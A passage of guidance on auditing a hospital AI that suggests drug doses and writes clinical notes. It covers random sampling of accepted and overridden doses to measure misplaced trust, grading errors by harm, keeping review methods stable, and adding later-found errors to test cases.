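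The hospital can test whether physicians can tell the AI's sound doses from its unsound ones by having someone independently check random samples of both accepted and overridden doses. Suppose physicians accept 940 of 1,000 doses and override 60, and the samples suggest that 3% of the accepted doses (about 28) and half of the overridden ones (30) were wrong. False trust is then only 3%, but physicians accepted about 28 of the 58 wrong doses, or 48%. If the hospital had checked only the overrides, it would have missed those 28.

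The log of opened sources helps explain the errors in the sample. If physicians accepted a wrong dose without opening the laboratory results, the decisive result should move to the first layer. If they opened the results and still accepted the dose, probably the results were hard to read or the physicians had too little time.

Reviewers should grade errors by the harm they could do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for four types of error and rated each error's potential harm from 0 to 5. The hospital should draw the sample itself, because physicians who choose which cases to review may pick the ones that already looked wrong.

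The checking method should also stay the same from month to month. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI products that write clinical notes, found that the measured error rate depends as much on the method as on the products. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in published audits but only 23.1% in the study's own audit. An apparent improvement may therefore only reflect a change of reviewers.

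Some errors are discovered only when a patient is harmed or a laboratory corrects a result. The builder should add these errors to the planted cases and repeat the test whenever the model or the display changes.
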